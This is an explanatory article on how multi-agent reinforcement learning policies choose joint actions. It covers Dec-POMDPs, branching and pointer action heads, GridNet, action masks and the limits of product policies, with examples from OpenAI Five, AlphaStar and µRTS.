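# How multi-agent reinforcement learning policies choose joint actions, and how their internal computation is read

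## One timestep with several agents to move

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a team or heroes in a computer game, act in the same environment at once. The environment advances in steps called timesteps, and each agent needs an action at every timestep. The actions that all agents take in one timestep form the *joint action*. One component of it, such as one agent's move or the target of its attack, is a *sub-action*.

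The *policy* is the rule that turns the available information into a joint action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Such networks are hard to design, mainly because each additional agent multiplies the number of possible joint actions. Finding out what a trained network computes internally is a separate problem, studied in interpretability research.

Two units are at a fork where the left and right corridors are each wide enough for one unit. In this timestep, each unit goes left or right. The team receives a reward of 1 if the units take different corridors and 0 if they collide in the same one. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study a game with these payoffs, which they call the XOR game, in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

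### From observation to sampled action

The *state* is the complete description of the environment at one moment. At the fork, it consists of where both units stand and what lies down each corridor. An *observation* is the part of the state that an agent receives. One observation can omit something that an earlier one contained, so an agent usually needs its *history*, the record of its past observations and actions. Amato warns in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. Many networks keep a running summary of the history in a recurrent layer, which takes its own previous output as an input at each timestep.

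From the history, the policy assigns a probability to every option. The network first produces one raw score per option, the *logit*, and the softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If one unit's logits at the fork are 2 for left and 0 for right, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The program then *samples*, drawing an option at random with those odds. This randomness is important during training because it makes the program try options that currently score low.

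OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the five-a-side game Dota 2 in 2019, chooses actions in a loop that runs on every fourth frame of the game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Each hero's network receives about 16,000 values, updates its memory and outputs a probability distribution over actions, from which the program samples one. Depending on the hero, there are between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from on an average timestep. A 45-minute game takes about 20,000 passes through this loop.

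Reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so learning algorithms work with the *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. The function $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return if the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ now and follow the policy afterwards. When agents cannot observe the state, both functions use histories instead. The fork lasts one step, so $Q$ is 1 for (left, right) and (right, left) and 0 for the other two joint actions. If each unit tosses a fair coin, $V$ is 0.5.

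The two main ways to learn from returns are value-based and policy-gradient methods. Value-based methods estimate $Q$ and then take the action with the highest estimate. The best known, Q-learning, moves its old estimate a small fraction of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s', \mathbf{a}')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Policy-gradient methods change the policy network's weights directly, so that actions with good returns become more probable. Many of them also learn a value function, the *critic*, and compare each outcome with the return it predicts. The policy is then called the *actor*.

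### Central and decentralised control

The phrase "several agents" can describe two different situations. In *central control*, one network receives all the available information and chooses a sub-action for every unit. Amato's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which commands its whole army as a single agent. In *decentralised control*, each agent acts only on its own observations. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark based on the same game, treats every soldier as an agent of this kind.

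The standard model of decentralised control is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or *Dec-POMDP*. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set it out in work that they first presented in 2000. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. In Amato's notation the model has these parts:

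| Part | Meaning | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Agents $1, \dots, n$ | Those who act | The two units |
| States $S$ | Complete descriptions of the environment | Positions, and what lies down each corridor |
| Actions $A_i$ | The options of agent $i$; the joint actions are $A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ | Left or right, so four joint actions |
| Transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | Probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ | Where the units end up |
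| Reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | One number for the whole team | 1 for different corridors, 0 for the same one |
| Observations $O_i$, with their probabilities | What agent $i$ may receive after each joint action | What each unit can see from its place |
| Horizon or discount | Number of steps, or the weight of later rewards | One step |

A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent. Agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its own history. Since nothing passes between the agents while they choose, the probability of a joint action is the product of the separate probabilities:

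$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

A joint policy of this form is a *product policy*.

Bernstein and his co-authors proved that decentralised control is computationally harder than central control. When a single agent observes the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. When the agent observes only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time. With two or more agents under partial observation, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and an exact solution will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their proof builds a game from a tiling puzzle. Each agent is given one position in a grid and must name a tile for it without knowing its partner's position. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if their separate policies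 describe the same legal tiling of the entire grid.

Amato illustrates the difficulty by counting policies, though the count cannot fully explain it. Suppose there are two agents with two actions each, two possible observations each and three steps. Each agent needs an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, which gives it $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies and the pair $128^2 = 16{,}384$. A central controller that receives both observations has $4^{21}$ policies, about 4.4 trillion. Its problem is still easier, because it can work back from the last step and choose the best joint action for each joint history separately. A decentralised agent can't optimise its choices separately, because each action must serve for everything its teammate might be observing at that moment.

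### When all agents receive the same observation

If every agent observes the full state, each can compute the whole joint action and carry out its own part. Five such agents are mathematically equivalent to one controller with five units. In *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, Flavin and Sen (2026) describe a team of $K$ agents, each with $D$ discrete and $C$ continuous sub-actions, as one agent with $K(D + C)$ sub-actions. They therefore treat the control of a single body with many sub-actions as a special case of multi-agent control and use multi-agent methods for it.

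A single-agent problem can also be treated as a multi-agent one. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each degree of freedom of a robot can be regarded as an agent that observes the global state and receives a team reward. Controlling a robot arm with seven motors is then formally the same problem as controlling a team of seven fully informed agents with a shared reward.

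Agents that pool their observations may still miss part of the state. They then face a single-agent problem with partial observation, and the controller still needs memory. The agents must also follow the *same* joint policy. At the fork, "first unit left, second unit right" is optimal and so is the reverse, but if each unit has learned a different one of these, both turn the same way. Amato notes that agents that learn separately need some extra coordination even under full observation.

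OpenAI Five falls between the textbook cases. Dota 2 hides the parts of the map that no friendly unit can see, but teammates share whatever is visible, so the five heroes' observations are nearly identical. This is close to one controller with a partial view, but the designers still gave each hero its own copy of the network, with its own memory and sampled action. What each agent can observe depends on the environment and does not dictate how engineers divide up the network.

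### A hundred thousand joint actions, fifty logits

A central controller can treat each joint action as one option and apply a single-agent method, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of units. Five units with 10 options each have $10^5 = 100{,}000$ joint actions, while a network that scores each unit's options separately needs only $5 \times 10 = 50$ logits. A sixth unit raises these figures to 1,000,000 and 60. Tavakoli and colleagues give the general rule that sub-actions with $n_1, \dots, n_N$ options produce $\prod_d n_d$ joint actions but need only $\sum_d n_d$ separate scores.

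OpenAI Five's recurrent layer has 4,096 units. A last layer connecting them to 100,000 outputs would need about 410 million weights, more than twice the 159 million parameters of OpenAI Five as a whole. Connecting them to 50 outputs takes about 205,000. Real action spaces are often far larger than this example. If each of five heroes had the minimum of 8,000 actions, the team would have about $3 \times 10^{19}$ joint actions. The hardest robot-control task that Tavakoli and colleagues tackled had 17 sub-actions with 33 options each, which makes about $6.5 \times 10^{25}$ combinations but only 561 options in total.

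Learning is probably a bigger problem than memory. With one score per joint action, a program that tries a joint action learns only about that combination, and no training run will visit more than a tiny fraction of $10^{25}$ combinations. Separate scores let the program reuse experience, because every attempt in which the third unit fires helps it learn the score for "third unit fires", whatever the other units do. However, 50 scores cannot describe every possible distribution over 100,000 joint actions. A network can also make the units' choices depend on one another by picking the five sub-actions in sequence, each based on the earlier ones, while still scoring only 10 options at a time.

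### Trunk, action heads and shared weights

Networks that score sub-actions separately tend to have a *trunk*, which turns observations into internal state, followed by *action heads*, the final layers that each turn this state into logits for the options of one sub-action. In OpenAI Five, the trunk consists of the observation processing and a recurrent layer, which alone holds 84% of the parameters. Separate layers project the trunk's state onto the action outputs and the value estimate. The *readout* is the policy's entire mapping from internal state to action probabilities. It does not include a *probe*, which is a classifier that a researcher attaches to the network afterwards to study it.

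A shared trunk saves computation and can also improve performance. Tavakoli and colleagues compared their design, a shared trunk with one head per sub-action, with fully separate networks. The separate networks' performance fell quickly as the number of sub-actions grew. They think this is probably because training signals from all the heads shape features in the shared trunk that help the heads choose compatible sub-actions. However, each head still chooses without knowing what the others have chosen.

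*Parameter sharing* means using one set of network weights for all agents. Unlike with a shared trunk, each agent runs the complete network on its own input, with its own memory. The network learns from the whole team's experience, and its size does not grow with the team. However, two copies with the same input and memory produce the same probabilities, so designers often add an input identifying the agent each copy controls. OpenAI Five has such an input. Without it, almost nothing would have distinguished its five heroes from one another.

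Sharing weights during learning is a mild case of *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The agents learn with information about the whole team, typically in a simulator that exposes the full state, and afterwards each one acts on its own observations. At the fork, the training program could use both units' positions and the contents of both corridors, but after training each unit would have to act on only what it sees. Central control doesn't have this restriction. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have formally defined the term, and he applies it to any use of information in training that is unavailable in execution.

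### Splitting the policy and splitting the value function

Designers can break up the joint action in two places, and the literature does not always keep them apart. To split the policy is to give each unit its own distribution over its own options, as in the product formula above. The split determines which joint behaviours the units can produce. To split the value function is to build $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the estimate for the whole joint action, out of a separate term for each unit. Fu and colleagues write this as

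$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = f_{\text{mix}}\big(Q_1(o_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(o_n, a_n);\, s\big)$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $f_{\text{mix}}$ is a function that combines the terms, in the simplest case a sum. That split determines which patterns of payoff the estimate can express.

At the fork, a split policy has two probabilities, one for each unit going left. A split value function has four scores, one for each unit and direction, and the program has to reconstruct the payoffs of all four joint actions from them. A system can split the policy without splitting the value function, or the reverse. Fu and colleagues describe the usual policy-gradient design for teams as having a separate actor for each agent and a single critic that takes in the global state. Value-based systems have no separate policy, so each unit takes the action with the highest score in its own term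 of the value function.

A decentralised team needs this arrangement to act, because no agent could search the joint actions without its teammates' observations. A central controller could search them, but it would have to compare 100,000 values at every timestep. Flavin and Sen argue that in their single-agent setting, the main purpose of splitting the value function is to avoid that search. If the terms combine in a suitable way, five separate searches over 10 options together find the same joint action.

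## How action heads turn network state into commands

The action heads turn the trunk's vector of numbers into complete commands that the game engine accepts, such as "the worker in column 3, row 2 moves south". They often have to do this for an army whose size changes during the game.

The strategy game µRTS is small enough to show how this works in full. Two players share a grid map, harvest resources, construct buildings and train units, each of which occupies one cell. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, made the game into a training environment for single machines. They wanted an affordable alternative to StarCraft II, where AlphaStar's training had taken 3,072 cores of Google's neural-network chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores for 44 days. A command to one unit has eight components, with these options on a 16×16 map:

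| Component | Options |
|---|---|
| Source unit (the cell of the unit that acts) | 256 |
| Action type (nothing, move, harvest, return, produce, attack) | 6 |
| Move direction | 4 |
| Harvest direction | 4 |
| Return direction | 4 |
| Produce direction | 4 |
| Produce type (what to build or train) | 7 |
| Attack target, relative to the attacker | 49 |

"Move south" for the worker in column 3, row 2 becomes [35, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The 35 is the cell number (3 + 2 × 16), the 1 means "move", and the 2 means "south". The engine reads only the parameters for the chosen action type.

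### One flat head or several branches

A head is often a single linear layer. It multiplies the trunk's output, a vector of width $d$, by a weight matrix with one column per option. A *flat head* has one column for every complete action. For a single µRTS command, it would need 256 × 6 × 4⁴ × 7 × 49 columns, or about 135 million. It could give every command its own probability, but it would be too large to train on a single machine in practice.

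*Branching heads* use the same trunk vector but give each component its own, much smaller matrix. The eight components need 256 + 78 = 334 logits. (*Gym-μRTS* gives the comparison as 301 against 50 million, which does not follow from the ranges it lists.) The program applies a softmax to each component separately and samples a value from each. The probability of the command is the product of the component probabilities, so its logarithm and the policy-gradient update are both sums over components. Huang and colleagues treat this split and action masks as essential, because without the two their agents did not begin to learn the full game.

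The branches can share a single output layer. Huang and Ontañón (2019), in *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS*, computed one vector of logits and split it into four parts, one each for the unit's column, its row, the action type and the direction.

Designers must also decide whether different action types share a parameter head. µRTS has separate direction parameters for moving, harvesting, returning and producing, which adds few logits because each has only four options. Separate heads need far more logits when the parameter is a position on a large board. Bamford and Ovalle (2021), in *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, give the example of BotBowl, a board game in which 17 action types need a position. On a 30×30 board, the action type and 17 separate position heads need 17 + 17 × 900 = 15,317 logits.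 Sharing one position head across all types would reduce this to 917.

Branching heads suit a fixed list of components, such as the motors of a robot. The number of units in an army varies, so the designer has to reserve a fixed number of slots, each with its own set of heads, and mask the empty ones. Training then updates the weights for slot 40 only in games where the army reaches forty units.

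### The same weights for every unit

Parameter sharing avoids the slots because the network runs once per unit and outputs 78 logits each time. It needs no head to choose the source unit, because each run is already for a known unit. When a unit dies, the network runs one fewer time. But the trunk's total compute grows with the number of units.

Huang and Ontañón compared this arrangement with a network that takes the whole map as input and outputs the coordinates of the unit to command. In the shared version, the program presented the units in rotation, one per timestep, each with a window of 3×3 or 5×5 cells around it. On maps of at most 8×8 cells, with harvesting as the only task, the shared version seemed to do better. They suspect that the other network spent training time learning to select units, since a command to a cell without a suitable unit did nothing. They did not use action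 masks, which remove this difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about later designs.

A cheaper variant repeats only the last layer. It relies on the transformer, a type of network that takes in a set of vectors and repeatedly updates each one with a weighted mixture of the others, a step called attention. Zwingenberger (2022), in *Transformers as Policies for Variable Action Environments*, built such a policy for Gym-µRTS:

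1. The program describes every entity on the map, whether friendly, hostile or neutral, with 91 numbers: 27 for its features and, on the 16×16 map, 64 for its position.
2. Five transformer layers update these vectors and return one *embedding* per entity, again 91 numbers long.
3. One linear layer with 7,176 parameters turns the embedding of each friendly unit into 78 logits.

The output has one row for each of the player's units, so the network doesn't reserve slots or compute anything for empty ground. Attention takes the most computation because it compares every entity with every other. Zwingenberger counted at most 40 entities at once on the 16×16 map, which makes 1,600 comparisons each time. With 1,000 entities there would be a million, and Zwingenberger leaves open whether that is feasible.

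Attention adds information about teammates' positions and current actions to each unit's embedding. The embedding doesn't include the commands those teammates are about to receive, because the program samples each unit's command separately after all the logits are computed. The joint policy is therefore a product policy, as with branching heads.

### Choosing a target by comparing vectors

An attack needs a target, and the set of possible targets also changes. In µRTS, 49 relative positions are enough to specify the target because units have short ranges. In Dota 2, a hero may have to choose among 189 units, and a head with 189 fixed columns would have to learn separately what to do with the unit in each slot.

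*Pointer selection* replaces the fixed columns with the entities' own embeddings. The network computes a *query* vector $q$ from its internal state, and the logit of candidate $j$ is the dot product of the query with that candidate's embedding $e_j$:

$$z_j = q \cdot e_j$$

A softmax over the candidates then gives the probabilities. For example, if the query is (1, 2) and the three candidate embeddings are (0, 1) for a wounded enemy, (1, 0) for a healthy enemy and (−1, 0) for a friend, the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If a fourth unit comes into view, the program computes one more dot product with the same weights. If two units swap places in the list, their scores swap too.

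In OpenAI Five, the action heads also choose a target unit by combining unit embeddings with the recurrent layer's state. Berner and colleagues send the embeddings of all 189 units directly to the heads, bypassing the recurrent layer. The input has a fixed number of places for each kind of unit. If fewer units are visible, zeros fill the remaining places, and if there are more, the program keeps those closest to the team's heroes.

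### One action for every map cell

GridNet, a design from 2019, gives every cell of the map an action, whether or not a unit stands there. In Gym-µRTS, the input is a stack of 27 grids, one for each feature of the cells. A convolutional network turns this stack into another of the same height and width, with 78 logits per cell. The program samples a command for every cell, and the engine carries out only those for cells that hold a friendly unit.

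A single pass handles all units, however many there are. But a 16×16 map needs 256 × 78 = 19,968 logits, and Zwingenberger counted only about 20 entities on it on average, including enemies and resources. More than nine tenths of the logits are therefore wasted on cells with nothing to command, and the waste grows with the area of the map.

GridNet can control several kinds of unit if it has additional heads. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (Creus Castanyer, 2023) applies this design to Lux AI, a competition in which robots and factories gather resources on a map of 48×48 cells. One head outputs the components of a robot action for each of the 2,304 cells, and another outputs one of four factory actions. The program adds the log-probabilities from both heads to get the log-probability of the joint action, which treats robots and factories as independent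 given the map. After 220 million training steps, which took 124 hours on eight GPUs, the agent survived the full 1,000 turns in many games, but its results varied widely. Creus Castanyer attributes this to the large differences between maps and to the changing number of factories.

For ten µRTS units on a 16×16 map, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Input to the head | Output for ten units | What drives the cost |
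|---|---|---|---|
| Flat head | One trunk vector | About 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ logits | Product of all option counts |
| Branching heads | One trunk vector | 780 logits in fixed slots | Sum of all option counts |
| Shared network, one run per unit | One trunk vector per unit | 78 logits, ten times | Number of units times the whole network |
| Shared head on transformer embeddings | One embedding per unit | 780 logits | Square of the number of entities |
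| GridNet | One feature vector per cell | 19,968 logits | Number of map cells |

### Action masks

Most options are illegal most of the time. For example, a worker at the top edge of the map cannot move north, and a soldier cannot construct a building. The rules of the game determine which options are legal, so the environment can supply a list of them, called the action mask. The usual method replaces the logit of each illegal option with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax.

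Suppose the network outputs these logits for the move direction of a worker at the top edge:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability without the mask | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Logit after masking | −10⁸ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability with the mask | 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The softmax redistributes north's 0.53 among the legal directions in proportion to their probabilities, so east remains 2.7 times as likely as south. The mask also changes learning. For a positive return, a policy-gradient update raises the sampled option's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that option's probability. If the worker went east, the changes are proportional to +0.58 for east, −0.16 for south, −0.42 for west and 0 for north. Illegal options therefore get no training signal in that state.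 The raw logit of 2 for north may mean nothing, so anyone who studies a network through its logits has to apply the mask first.

Some programs apply the mask when sampling actions but ignore it when computing the update. That works well enough in simple tasks, but Huang and colleagues found it clearly worse in the full game. They also found that masking only the action type, as the StarCraft II learning environments do, made little difference, while masking the parameters as well improved performance considerably. They think StarCraft agents would also benefit from full masks, but they did not test this.

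A mask can also make one sub-action depend on another. Suppose move and attack share the direction head above, the worker is still at the top edge of its own territory, and the only enemy is in the cell to the north. If the program has sampled "attack", north is the only legal direction and gets probability 1. If it has sampled "move", the enemy blocks north, and the other three directions get the table's probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The logits are the same in both cases. A mask fixed before sampling would have to allow all four directions, which would let through commands such as "attack east".

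Bamford and Ovalle turn this into a general scheme, the *conditional action tree*. The environment supplies a tree of the commands that are legal in the current state. The program starts at the root, samples the first component under the root's mask, moves to the matching branch and finds there the mask for the next component. In symbols, with $c_k$ for component $k$ and $m_k$ for its mask,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(m_0)\prod_k p(m_{k+1} \mid c_k)\; p(c_k \mid m_k, s)$$

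With a conditional mask, the network can compute all its logits in one pass, and the action components still depend on one another. The mask creates this dependence only by excluding combinations that the rules make impossible, so it has no effect on combinations that are legal but bad.

The same limit applies between units. GridNet receives all its masks before it samples any actions, so the masks cannot reflect what another unit is about to do. At the fork, the masks allow both units to go left or right, so they don't prevent a collision.

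### GridNet against Unit Action Simulation

Huang and colleagues compared GridNet with their own method, *Unit Action Simulation* (UAS), which commands one unit at a time. With two workers and a base on a 4×5 map, UAS works like this:

1. The network receives the game state and samples a source unit, with a mask that leaves only the cells of friendly units that can act.
2. The program asks the game for the 78-entry mask of that unit, and samples its action type and parameters.
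3. The program computes a simulated game state in which the unit has received this command, and feeds it back to the network.
4. When all three units have commands, the program throws the simulated states away and sends the three commands to the real game together.

GridNet would run once on the same map, output 20 commands and have the game execute three. The important difference is in the third step. The second unit's input already shows the first unit's command, so UAS produces an autoregressive joint policy, with the simulator carrying the information from one unit to the next. (Sampling in sequence is the subject of a later section.)

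Zwingenberger objects that UAS needs a program that can predict a command's effect. UAS also works properly only in deterministic games, because if chance is involved, each command could lead to several simulated states. µRTS meets both conditions, but many environments do not.

Each agent trained for 300 million steps and then played 100 games against each of 13 scripted or search-based opponents. These are the best versions, with Zwingenberger's transformer for comparison:

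| Agent on the 16×16 map | Win rate | Shaped return | Training steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAS | 91% | 137.6 | 300 million | 64 |
| GridNet | 89% | 180.8 | 300 million | 117 |
| Transformer | 76% | 189.7 | 100 million | 59 |

The two-point gap between UAS and GridNet does not show which head is better, because Huang and colleagues trained each version four times but evaluated only the best run, and the two agents also had different convolutional trunks. Both agents played on a single map and always from the same corner. The experiment does show that agents with either head can beat earlier µRTS competition winners on one GPU.

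The shaped return in the table is the sum of rewards that the designers added to speed up learning, such as +1 for each resource harvested and +4 for each combat unit produced. GridNet's shaped return was much higher than UAS's. Its agents produced more barracks and combat units and learned to harvest with three workers, which Huang and colleagues had not seen in any existing program. They suspect the methods differ because UAS credits reward to individual unit commands, while GridNet credits it to the whole joint action.

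The transformer's low win rate has a similar explanation. In recordings, the agent destroyed all but one of the opponent's units, then kept harvesting, even from the opponent's resources, before finishing the game. Sometimes it never finished. The rewards were at fault, so the low win rate is weak evidence about the head. Zwingenberger also claims to have used half the computing resources of the GridNet agent, but the transformer trained for a third as many steps. It took about 35 minutes per million steps, compared with 23 for GridNet and 13 for UAS. These figures are rough because the projects used different hardware, and at least some of the GridNet runs used a university cluster.

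### The action outputs of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Each of OpenAI Five's heroes chooses a *primary action*, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, along with three kinds of parameter. *Delay* picks which of the next four frames the action happens on. *Unit selection* picks one of the 189 units. *Offset* picks a point on a 9×9 grid around the hero or the selected unit. With up to 30 primary actions, there are 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, but separate heads for the four choices need only 30 + 4 + 189 + 81 = 304 logits.

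The network outputs a value for every parameter at every timestep. Which of them the game uses depends on the primary action:

| Kind of primary action | Example | Parameters in use |
|---|---|---|
| No target | Switching an item's mode | Delay |
| Point | Move | Delay, offset from the hero |
| Unit | Attack | Delay, unit |
| Area around a unit | The hero Sniper's Shrapnel spell | Delay, unit, offset from that unit |
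| Teleport | Town Portal Scroll | Delay, teleport unit, offset from that unit |
| Ward | Placing an observer ward | Delay, ward offset |

During training, Berner and colleagues left unused parameters out of the update because their gradients would have been pure noise. They also split some heads. A single unit-selection head learned to aim spells in a fight very well, but teleporting is rare and serves a different purpose, moving heroes across the map. The other spells would have overwhelmed its training signal, so they gave teleporting its own head. They gave offsets three heads for a similar reason. This is a drawback of sharing parameter heads, which saves many logits in BotBowl. The delay head was useless, since the network never learned to time its actions and did better when they took place on the first frame.

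In OpenAI Five, simple filters remove primary actions that are unavailable, for example because a spell has not recharged. In the matches against the world champions, an average of 8.1 actions remained. The unit head has no complete mask, so the network can choose an invalid target, in which case the order does nothing. OpenAI Five still became superhuman, so strong play does not require full masks, though it had about 180 days of training on a huge cluster to make up for wasted attempts. Hand-written rules, rather than the network, control some decisions, including which items the heroes buy.

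The five heroes' copies of the network exchange information only before the action heads. Just before the recurrent layer, the copies pool a quarter of their input vectors by taking the maximum of each entry across all five. A hero can therefore respond to information that only a teammate's copy receives, such as the teammate's previous action. It cannot respond to a teammate's current action, because the pooling happens before any hero has sampled one.

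AlphaStar links its sub-actions more closely than a conditional action tree does. Bamford and Ovalle contrast it with DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents, from 2017. DeepMind defined a policy for those agents in which each component of a command depended on the earlier ones, but then sampled the components independently given the state. AlphaStar restores the dependence. It first chooses the action type, which determines the arguments the command needs. It then chooses those arguments, using embeddings of its earlier choices as inputs and masks to remove invalid options. Earlier choices therefore change the logits as well as the mask, which is all they change in a conditional action tree, so the network can learn that a legal combination is a bad idea.

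### Arithmetic cost and running time

Flavin and Sen give formulas for the cost of one forward pass, the computation that leads from an observation to the logits. Let $E$ be the cost of the trunk, $d$ the width of its last layer, $H$ the number of sub-actions and $|\mathcal{A}_h|$ the number of options of sub-action $h$. "Independent" here means that every sub-action has an entire network to itself. The last column takes five sub-actions with 10 options each, a trunk of one million multiplications and a width of 256:

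| Design | Cost of a forward pass | Multiplications in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (one flat head) | $O\big(E + d\prod_h \lvert\mathcal{A}_h\rvert\big)$ | 26.6 million |
| Branching heads | $O\big(E + d\sum_h \lvert\mathcal{A}_h\rvert\big)$ | 1.01 million |
| Independent networks | $O\big(H \cdot E + d\sum_h \lvert\mathcal{A}_h\rvert\big)$ | 5.01 million |

Branching always needs the fewest multiplications, but the order of the other two can change. With four sub-actions instead of five, the flat head needs 3.6 million multiplications and the independent networks need 4.0 million.

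Running time can follow a different order, because a GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once. It is slowed by work that has to wait for earlier results and by the fixed overhead of starting each operation. The independent networks do not need one another's results, so they can run side by side and take only as long as the slowest one. A flat head is a single large matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently, and extra columns add almost no time as long as the weights fit into memory. Networks that sample in sequence do as much arithmetic as the independent ones, but each must wait for the one before. Flavin and Sen conclude that flat heads often run faster than branching heads, despite doing far more arithmetic.

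The argument is weaker for branching heads than for sequential ones. If the branches are linear layers on the same trunk vector, the program can compute them in one multiplication and split the result, as Huang and Ontañón did, which removes most of the overhead. The argument also depends on the flat head being small. Most of the joint action spaces in Flavin and Sen's experiments had between 300 and 6,000 options, far fewer than the 100,000 in the example above.

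In Gym-µRTS, GridNet computes commands for every cell in one pass, using the same arithmetic however many units a player has. UAS runs the network and the simulator again for each unit. Huang and colleagues report that UAS is faster when a player has few units and GridNet is faster when there are many.

Whether delay or the amount of arithmetic matters more also depends on whether the policy is playing or training. Delay matters more in a live match. OpenAI Five has to act every 133 milliseconds, and the game continues while the network computes, so its heroes respond 167 to 267 milliseconds after an unexpected event. In training, its GPUs process observations from many games in batches of about 60. Once these batches keep a GPU fully occupied, extra multiplications take extra time, so the design with less arithmetic processes more games.

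## What independent action heads can and cannot represent

Branching heads, GridNet and the µRTS transformer all compute their logits before sampling each sub-action separately, so their joint policies are product policies. This limits what a team can do, though less than some papers claim.

A general joint policy can give each joint action any probability, so five units with 10 options each have 99,999 probabilities to set freely. A product policy multiplies the units' separate probabilities, so it has only 45, nine for each unit. At the fork the numbers are three and two, and a joint distribution is a product exactly when

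$$P(\text{left, left})\,P(\text{right, right}) = P(\text{left, right})\,P(\text{right, left})$$

If a policy plays each of the two good joint actions half the time, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.25, so no pair of independent heads can produce that policy.

The agents' actions are independent only given their inputs. *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) makes this point about IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, three policy-gradient algorithms for teams. Their agents sample independently by construction, but shared observations can correlate their actions. Suppose both units at the fork can see a lamp that is lit half the time, and they go (left, right) when it is lit and (right, left) when it is dark. Someone who recorded the actions but not the lamp would see both solutions equally often and no collisions, although the units follow a product policy.

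The same restriction applies within a single unit's command. Suppose a unit should move north half the time and attack south half the time. If both action types share one direction head, the unit will move south in a quarter of cases and attack north in another quarter. µRTS has the advantage of a separate direction parameter for each action type, so one head can always choose north and the other south. The engine ignores the direction for the action type that wasn't chosen, so the policy can represent the mixture exactly.

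### Vodka with pickles, milk with cereal

In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues compare a joint controller, which can produce any distribution over complete actions, with a factored controller, which has an independent sub-policy for each component of the action. In their example, one sub-policy chooses a drink and the other chooses food. They suppose that the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal 90% of the time.

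A factored controller can get the proportions of each item right by choosing vodka with probability 0.1 and, separately, pickles with probability 0.1. It then serves these meals:

| | Pickles | Cereal |
|---|---|---|
| Vodka | 1% (target 10%) | 9% (target 0%) |
| Milk | 9% (target 0%) | 81% (target 90%) |

The mismatched meals add up to 18%, and vodka with pickles is almost never served. Changing the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the controller chooses vodka with probability $p$ and pickles with probability $q$, it serves a mismatched meal with probability $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$. This is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are both 0 or both 1, so the controller can avoid mismatched meals only by serving the same matched meal every day.

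Central training does not help either. Peshkin and colleagues prove that, for a factored controller, a central gradient update is identical to separate updates by agents that do not observe each other's choices, because each agent's weights appear only in its own term of the joint log-probability.

With memory, however, both sub-policies could count days and serve vodka with pickles every tenth day and milk with cereal on the others, without any randomness. The day count would coordinate their choices, as the lamp did at the fork.

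### The fork with shared and separate policies

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second unit go left. The expected reward is the probability that they take different corridors:

$$J(p, q) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

If the units share one policy and have no input to tell them apart, each goes left with the same probability $\alpha$. The expected reward is then $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, one unit can always go left and the other always right ($p = 1$, $q = 0$), which gives a reward of 1.

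Fu and colleagues prove both results, and also that policy-gradient learning with separate policies can find an optimal solution. The slope of $J$ is $1 - 2q$ in the direction of $p$ and $1 - 2p$ in the direction of $q$. From $p = 0.55$ and $q = 0.45$ the slopes are +0.1 and −0.1, so the updates push the two policies further apart until one unit always goes left and the other always goes right. At $p = q = 0.5$ both slopes are zero, but the randomness of sampled updates soon moves the policies off this point. (Common value-decomposition methods cannot even represent the payoffs of this game, as a later section explains.)

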